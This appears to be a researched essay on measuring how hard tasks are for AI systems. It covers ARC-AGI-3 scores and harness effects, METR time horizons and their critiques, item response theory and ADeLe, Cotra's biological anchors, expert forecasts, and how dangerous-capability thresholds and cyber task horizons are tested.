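ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games designed to test how quickly a player can work out something unfamiliar. Each game has several levels and appears on a 64×64 grid of 16 colours. The player can press at most five keys, undo a move and click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal.

There are 16^4,096 possible pictures, or about 10^4,932. Far fewer situations can arise in a game, because a few objects move in fixed ways. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries. At exactly that rate, random play would solve a level in about 17 minutes on average if each try took 100 actions and the game ran at 1,000 frames per second.

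The scoring rules out this approach. A level's score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a cap slightly above 1 to limit the effect of lucky shortcuts. Taking twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. The score therefore comes close to measuring sample complexity directly, and a large part of the difficulty comes from this standard rather than from the grid.

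The designers tested 486 members of the public, whose median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. They report that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, which rewarded luck, and later became a more typical player.

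The table shows scores on the 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. A harness is the software that sends the model each frame and passes its action back to the game. Between moves, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
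|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at these puzzles even though it had solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI traced much of the failure to memory. The harness in use that July discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once a conversation grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the same public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

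ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own tests, which matters because OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a low score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels when it kept its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the near-perfect result and notes that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after publication. But the harness only let the model remember what it had worked out, as a human player would, and contained no knowledge of the games.

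People are still much cheaper than models. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817, or about $340 per game. Costs can be lower on the 25 public games, where ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a perfect score for $2,986, or about $120 per game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and then use it to plan.

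Results on the public games are weaker evidence, because developers can study those games while designing their software. With one specially built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

### What pretraining saves

No model could learn one of these games from scratch in a few dozen moves. A pretrained model has already learned much about how walls, keys and enemies usually behave, so it has fewer possibilities to rule out.

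Suppose each move eliminates half of the rules a player still considers possible. A player who starts with 10^30 equally likely rules needs about 100 moves to find the right one, while a player who starts with 1,000 needs ten. Pretraining can change which of these players the model resembles, even though the game and its number of states stay the same.

The system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, uses a pretrained model that anyone can download and doesn't adjust the model's weights on the test games. Its agents try short series of actions, then record in files the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on a competition's public leaderboard with one GPU and nine hours of computing. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition instead trained a small network to predict which actions would change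 the screen, and scored 12.58%. The two competitions used different games, so the gap in scores is only a rough guide to what pretraining contributes.

Pretraining uses little compute per task only because the total is spread over many tasks. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests that this happened with earlier ARC puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering without being told it. Developers can generate millions of lookalike puzzles and train a model on them, which leaves it little to work out in the test. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent this by making the private games different from the public ones, but the published scores don't show how much of the improvement since March came from such training.

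### What differs between the four tasks

| | Protein structure | Proof | Robots and cars | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal size | 10^300 shapes | unlimited | 7 × 10^20 actions per step (robot hand) | 10^4,932 pictures |
| Fast, accurate simulator | no | not needed | only in part | yes, but every action counts |
| Exact check on results | known structures | proof checker | rarely | level completed or not |
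| Existing data | plentiful | plentiful | scarce for robots | 25 public games |
| Help from general pretraining | none | large | some | large |
| Cost of a mistake | low | very low | often high | wasted actions |

None of these advantages is essential. AlphaFold 2 had no fast simulator or general pretraining, but it had decades of laboratory results. ARC-AGI-3 offers very little data of its own, and pretraining made up for that. A robot learning to handle objects has less of almost all these advantages, and its mistakes have worse consequences. The nominal size of a task's state space doesn't track these differences.

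### Did the choice of cases decide the answer?

Someone who chose Hex boards instead of these four tasks would conclude that size predicts difficulty very well. Protein structure and mathematical proof are also famous partly because AI succeeded at them despite their size. Problems with equally large spaces get less attention when AI has made no progress on them.

Comparisons within a single task are less open to this objection. ARC-AGI-3's grid and actions stayed the same while the best score rose from 0.5% to 100% in nine months. DeepMind's median error in the same blind test fell from 6.6 ångströms with the first AlphaFold in 2018 to 0.96 with AlphaFold 2 two years later, on a new set of proteins. The number of possible shapes can't explain that improvement. These cases are enough to show that size doesn't determine difficulty.

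Examples like Go and protein folding can't show how weakly state-space size and difficulty are related across real tasks. That would take an agreed way of counting states and a large sample of tasks, like the 155 environments in BRIDGE, chosen without regard to how well AI does on them. The counting method matters because it can change which task is larger. Levinthal's protein has far more possible shapes than Go has positions if each rotation has ten settings, but fewer if each has three, which gives 3^300, or about 10^143, shapes.

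The objection applies more strongly to the explanation based on data, checking and low-stakes mistakes, because four cases can't separate the effects of five factors. Driving shows that high stakes don't make a task unlearnable. The best support for the explanation comes from experiments that changed one thing at a time. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence databases, AlphaFold 2's average accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. Most proteins were barely affected, but a few lost more than 20 points. Removing either database alone lowered the average by less than one point, because each could largely make up for the loss of the other.

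## What predicts difficulty for today's general-purpose AI agents?

For software work, the best-tested predictor of whether an AI agent will succeed at a task is how long the task takes a skilled person. This time separates easy tasks from hard ones well when tasks range from seconds to many hours, but it is much less useful for comparing two tasks of similar length. The length of task an agent can handle in programming also doesn't apply to other kinds of work.

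Formal size does little to predict difficulty for these agents. In these tests, they mostly type commands into a computer terminal, so they have the same practically unlimited choice of actions in a one-minute task as in an eight-hour one.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, tests what AI models can do on their own. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. A computer program scores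 every answer.

METR's researchers first timed people on the tasks. Most of these people had several years of professional experience, and their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of tasks for which they had no usable timings.

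They then ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded whether it succeeded. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2, so h is the time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 0.86, a typical slope for the models of the time, the curve gives a 77% chance of success on a one-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task.

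A four-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A long list of small jobs also doesn't count as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand agents could do them in parallel.

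Kwa and colleagues estimated that GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months. Progress has since sped up. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. An increase from one hour to 27 over those 20 months is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, but this is only a rough check because the tasks changed.

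### Why the measurement is getting harder

The November report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, researchers need many tasks that it fails, and METR has had trouble creating them quickly enough. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025.

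METR (2026) enlarged the set in January with its Time Horizon 1.1 update. The set then had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate the times for the rest. Timing people on such tasks is expensive, since one attempt can take several working days and may fail.

In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Choices in the analysis also matter more when few hard tasks remain. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

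Some of the new tasks in the November report are open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about them. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Any test of research ability has to include tasks like these, but a person has to judge the answers, and judges can disagree. Measurement is therefore harder partly because evaluators are running out of hard tasks and partly because they are moving to work that no program can mark.

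### How well does human time predict success on a single task?

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans explained about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over all their models. The wide range of task lengths raises that figure, because predicting that a model will do better on a three-second task than on an eight-hour one is easier than predicting which of two half-hour tasks it will fail.

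Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared the estimates with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

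The way METR timed people may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time makes a task longer without making it harder for a model.

Repeated runs show that something other than length usually decides whether a model succeeds at a task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, six runs would all agree on only about 3% of them. Across all the models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about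 60% predicted by a curve like METR's. So a 50% chance mostly reflects ignorance about which tasks a model can do, since the model usually succeeds or fails quite consistently on a given task.

### Messy work

One candidate for that missing factor is what METR calls messiness. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that real work often has and tests usually lack, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the set.

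Feedback seems to be an important part of what makes a task difficult for agents. Two of the hardest tasks for models, relative to task length, were "blackbox" and "symbolic regression". Both involve guessing a hidden function when each test of a guess takes substantial resources. Scarce feedback makes games harder to learn, and here it also hampers an agent that is already trained, because the agent can't determine whether its solution works or what to fix.

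These results cover only a narrow range of messiness. None of METR's original tasks involved dealing with other people or agents, very few penalized a single mistake, and software scored them all. METR says performance drops substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. So the similar trends are reassuring about somewhat messy software tasks, but they can't show how quickly agents are improving at managing a project or choosing what to research.

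### How far do horizons differ between domains?

Horizons differ enormously between domains. According to a METR note (2026), they are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

For some of these comparisons, METR had only a model's overall score and had to infer its time horizon from that. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) tested this method on METR's own tasks. The results were within a factor of two of the full method's, a difference too small to explain a 40-fold gap.

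The contrast is even starker on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, but it scored almost nothing on these games, which people typically played for only a few minutes each.

Even benchmarks on similar subjects can give the same model very different time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a set of unusual machine-learning problems and gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, over six times METR's figure. Horizons grow rapidly on both sets of tasks, doubling about every five months on WeirdML.

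In a few domains, human time barely predicts success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation for questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found that human time only weakly predicts success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and METR's note says its author doesn't know why price didn't predict success. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, the length at which it reaches 50% has no useful meaning.

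### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why longer tasks are harder. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggests that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. One failure ruins the whole attempt. If the agent has a 50% horizon of h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

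2^(−t/h).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, where h is the half-life. An agent with a four-hour horizon completes a one-hour task with probability 2^(−1/4), or 84%. A two-hour task is like two one-hour tasks in a row, so the probability is 0.84 × 0.84 = 71%. For a four-hour task it is 50%, and for an eight-hour task it is 25%.

To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, solve 2^(−t/h) = 0.8. This gives

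t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 × h,

or about 77 minutes for this agent. So the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% one. The 99% horizon is only 1.45% of it, or about three and a half minutes. An employer who needs that much reliability would have to wait for roughly six more doublings of the horizon before handing over a four-hour task.

The model is attractive because it describes each agent with a single number, but METR's data depart from it. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the model predicts a factor of about three. This evidence against the model is weaker than it looks, because METR's curve has only two parameters, so results on very hard tasks can shift the 80% estimate.

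The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a bigger problem. An agent with a half-life of ten minutes should complete 87% of two-minute tasks and only 12.5% of 30-minute ones, but they found that tasks in that range were about equally hard. The unanimous runs are also hard to explain, because if failures happened at random, an agent near its horizon would often fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next.

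Part of the trouble may be that tasks of the same length have different failure rates. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each group follows Ord's formula exactly, but the average doesn't:

| Human time | Ord's model, 4-hour half-life | Logistic curve, 4-hour horizon | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
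| 15 minutes | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 77% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 23% | 25% |

The mixture comes close to the logistic curve. At 16 hours, nearly all of its successes are on easy tasks, so the success rate falls more slowly than a single half-life would predict. Agents can also recover from mistakes, which Ord's simplest model leaves out. Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failures by the later model o1. Ord's formula is still a useful first estimate of reliability from a horizon, but it underestimates success on long tasks.

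### Difficulty estimated from results

Another approach is to let the results determine which tasks are hard. Psychologists developed item response theory to analyse exams in this way. In its usual form, the probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. With a = 1, a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a task of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 12% chance at difficulty 4.

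A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models succeeded at which tasks, choosing the values that make those results most probable under the formula. A task that only the strongest models complete gets a high difficulty, and a model that completes such tasks gets a high ability.

METR's curve uses the same formula but takes the logarithm of human time as the difficulty instead of estimating it. Nguyen and Fithian combined the two approaches. In their model, a task's difficulty depends partly on human time, partly on the family of similar tasks it belongs to and partly on the task itself. On task families left out of the fitting, their model predicted results better than a METR-style curve on all 12 of their accuracy measures, though most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

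They also found that the abilities of the leading models, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So the human timings hardly affect the comparison between those models, which could be made from the success rates alone. The timings do provide a unit that people understand, and an estimate of difficulty for a task that no model has tried.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each model a single ability score. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark. If models A and B both took one benchmark, and B and C both took another, then A and C can be compared through B. Such links connect models released years apart, even though the old benchmarks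 are too easy for the newer models and the new ones would have been impossible for the older models.

However, an ECI score has no natural meaning. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The index also doesn't estimate the difficulty of individual tasks, so researchers can't use it to tell which of two questions in a benchmark is harder.

Analysts nevertheless use the index to measure the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment that Anthropic's models gained ECI points about twice as fast after October 2025 as before. Under the index's formula, equal gains in points mean equal changes in the log-odds of success on a given benchmark, but not necessarily in how useful or dangerous a model is.

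Others convert ECI scores into time horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. That is plausible, given how much messiness matters in METR's own data. But the conversion extends METR's scale beyond the tasks it was built on, and the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from errors in that conversion.

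### Difficulty rated from the task itself

Researchers can also rate a task by reading it. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They wrote guidelines for rating 18 demands that a question can make, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, specialist knowledge and how unusual the question is. The time a competent person would need is only one of these demands, called volume.

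A language model uses the guidelines to give each question a level on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above. The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks this way and gave them to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they found the level at which the model succeeds half the time, much as METR does with the time tasks take humans. A model might reach level 5 on knowledge of chemistry but only level 3 on quantitative reasoning. It would then probably fail a question that needs a little chemistry and level 4 quantitative reasoning, and the ratings would identify quantitative reasoning as the reason.

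Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict its success on individual questions from only the 18 ratings. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, says the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The ratings had the largest advantage over other methods, such as training a language model on the text of the questions, when the test used kinds of task or whole benchmarks that were absent from the program's training data.

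An accuracy of 88% is impressive only if guessing would do much worse. If a model answers 75% of the questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 75% of the time. The questions also require a short piece of reasoning or knowledge, not hours of work with software tools. ADeLe's results are a good reason to try rating agent tasks in the same way, but they don't show that this would work.

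### Comparing the measures

A useful measure of difficulty should be available before any model tries the task, rank tasks correctly for new kinds of model, and work across domains. None of these measures meets all three criteria.

| Measure | Available before any model tries the task? | Same ranking for new kinds of model? | Holds across domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Yes, if people can do the task | Fairly well for language models so far | No, horizons differ by 40–100 times or more |
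| Item response theory | No | Only if they find the same tasks hard | Only if one ability score is enough |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | Only if they find the same benchmarks hard | Covers many, but averages over differences |
| ADeLe | Yes, from the text of the task | Ratings stay the same, but each model needs a new profile | Promising on short questions |

Human time does well on the first test, though at a price. *BRIDGE* (2026), which has no connection with the set of game environments of that name, criticises METR's method for requiring a new study of people for every benchmark and proposes predicting human times from the models' results. That saves money, but it gives up the advantage of knowing the difficulty in advance. (The effective horizon has the same drawback.)

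On the second test, the evidence comes almost entirely from language models. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, so models often fail at the same tasks. But these models learned from similar text and by similar methods. Quite different tasks might be hard for a system trained mainly on video or on physical experience, and a difficulty estimate based on today's models would then be misleading. ADeLe should work better for such a system, because its ratings describe what a task requires, and each model's strengths are measured separately. However, the researchers chose its 18 demands with today's tests in mind, and a new kind of model could have a weakness that none of them covers.

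The third test favours measures with several dimensions. A single ability score can't describe a model that completes programming tasks that take humans 12 hours but can't find its way around a simple game. Human time is the simplest measure for ranking software tasks alone, and it has the longest record. A profile like ADeLe's is better suited to predicting whether skill in one domain will carry over to another, though nobody has yet tested it enough on long tasks.

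### Does human time measure the task or the human?

The time a task takes people is only a proxy for how hard it is for AI, because of Moravec's paradox. Ord notes that some problems in spatial reasoning and intuitive physics are easy for people but hard for AI, while other tasks would take a person an extremely long time and an AI system almost none. Human time also depends on people's training, and not only on the difficulty of the work.

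In METR's data, how well human completion times predict AI performance depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues collected a handful of real problems from one of METR's software projects. The project's maintainers solved them 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and three AI models never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. Across the problems, the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. With so few problems, this is only suggestive, but it makes sense because contractors and models both start without knowing the project.

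METR largely accepts the criticism. In its January note, it says that horizons depend on the domain and on which people are timed, that they are imprecise, and that many readers draw conclusions from them that the evidence doesn't fully support. But it defends the trend. If METR had timed people who were all twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. The tasks also span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so random errors in individual timings have little effect on the slope.

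An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It included the uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

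The defence doesn't work for errors that grow with the length of the task. Suppose METR's estimates are right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for 16-hour tasks. Models that seem to have progressed from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, have really progressed from one to eight, which is three. If that took 16 months, the true doubling time is 5.3 months instead of four. METR raises this worry in its note, since most of its longest tasks have no human timings. ErnestScribbler points to the possibility that METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, a similar bias that the public data can't rule out.

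## What would better difficulty measures change in forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

Better difficulty measures would mainly change the dates in forecasts of dangerous capabilities. If AI agents keep improving at their late-2026 rate, a fourfold error in estimating a task's difficulty moves the predicted date by about seven months. Mistaking one kind of work for another can move it by up to two years. Better measures could also help testers decide what to test and how soon, but even much better ones couldn't replace testing models on safe versions of dangerous tasks.

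### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could make the economy grow ten times faster. It then estimates when someone could afford that computation. The "anchors" are biological quantities, such as the computing power of a human brain.

Three versions of one calculation carry most of the weight. It assumes a neural network that performs F = 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, and has about P = 3 × 10^14 parameters, or adjustable weights. With her central values for the other numbers,

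training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8.

The last part, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of data points the network needs. H is Cotra's horizon length, the seconds of experience (at human speed) needed to get one useful piece of feedback. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes horizon length as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change made the system better or worse. Doubling H doubles the compute in this formula, whereas Hilton and colleagues' digit experiment suggests a fixed amount plus a part that grows with horizon length.

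Cotra's own example was a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that it would need at least 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second, and she took an hour of play as the horizon length. The formula then gives 6.5 × 10^10 hour-long data points at 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP each, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which would cost $200 million at her 2020 prices. If a single second of play were enough to give useful feedback, the cost would be about $60,000.

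For transformative AI, Cotra considered three ranges of H.

| Range | Horizon length | Median horizon length | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |

Raising this one input from one second to 32 years multiplies the compute by nine orders of magnitude. The median estimates for the short and long ranges are seven orders of magnitude apart. (Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but the range's stated span and median imply 1.7 weeks.)

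Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought transformative AI might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among animals over whole generations, which suggests a horizon of months or years. But developers might avoid such a long horizon by having models imitate experts, letting people reward promising early steps, or splitting long tasks into short ones.

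Training also mixes skills of different lengths, and their average length depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the data goes to one-second skills, the same share of the remainder goes to skills ten times as long, and so on. The overall horizon length is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

### How the forecast fared

Cotra's forecast centred on the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to the growth of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it. Cotra's figures implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The largest mistake was in algorithmic progress, which made training about three times as efficient each year rather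 than the roughly 1.3 times she had expected. With the corrected numbers, a 2023 revision of her model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

That mistake also came from misjudging difficulty. Cotra relied mainly on a study of how much less computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithmic progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so it was a poor guide to progress on the hardest problems.

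The post argues that horizon length mattered much less because the extreme ranges cancel out, so keeping only the middle range barely changes the forecast. That is true of Cotra's weighted average, which landed in the middle because nobody knew which range was right. But someone who was sure of the short range and someone who was sure of the long one would have disagreed by seven orders of magnitude, which is about 13 years of growth at 3.6 times a year, or nearly seven years at 10.7.

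METR's time horizon describes what a trained model can do, while Cotra's horizon length is how long a model waits for feedback during training. Astral Codex Ten also says that METR's results rule out a horizon of seconds, since agents can now do tasks that take people hours, but this confuses the two measures. A model trained mostly to predict the next word, with feedback at every word, can still complete a task that takes a day. If anything, such a model is evidence for short horizons in Cotra's sense.

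*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute required was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can check her estimate directly until someone trains a system that meets her definition, but the objection is right that correcting the growth rates doesn't validate the anchors.

Later forecasters replaced the anchors with measured performance. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to predict when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. The group has since given more weight to uplift, or how much AI speeds up people's work.

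Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They all now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Three months earlier, the member of the group who expected it soonest gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

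### Expert forecasts about games

Forecasts about games are useful for checking intuition because everyone can see whether they came true.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion after 39 years |
| 1968 | David Levy, chess master | No program will beat him in a match within ten years | He won his bet in 1978 |
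| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go player | A hundred years or more until a computer beats people at Go | 19 years |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of a leading Go program | Perhaps ten years until a program beats the best Go players | Under two years |

Go had the same number of positions when Hut made his forecast in the *New York Times* in 1997, when Coulom made his in *Wired* in 2014, and when AlphaGo won in 2016, so that number could not have been used to predict when programs would win. Coulom knew the best programs of the time as well as anyone, but they relied on tree search without the deep networks that AlphaGo added. Simon and Newell made the opposite mistake about chess, which has far fewer positions, by expecting a program to win too soon.

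Four well-known forecasts show that experts in a task can still make large errors in either direction when they forecast it. These cases can't show how accurate experts usually are, since people remember the spectacular failures.

Forecasts are also hard to check when the tasks used to measure progress change. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March she considered this much too low and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, which is close to the first forecast, but METR had switched to new, harder tasks, so we can't use this figure to tell which forecast was better.

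### Capability thresholds

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. The threshold is usually a real-world outcome, such as giving a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. Testers can't let anyone try that, so they use safer tasks as stand-ins. To choose these tasks, they have to judge difficulty, because a stand-in should be about as hard as the dangerous task, and for similar reasons.

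In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance. The worry is reasonable because companies test one model at a time and improvement between models can be abrupt. According to Cotra, the longest measured time horizon on software tasks rose from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart.

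Testers also have to decide how reliable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one approach that works, much like Zhou and Riis's champion in Nim, whereas a safeguard has to hold in every situation, like their expert. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

### Cyberattacks

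Cybersecurity is well suited to measuring difficulty because testers can build vulnerable practice systems and a program can check whether a model broke in. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of such tasks. In mid-2025 the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert six minutes, and this time horizon was doubling about every five months. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledged that the models had only one attempt at each task.

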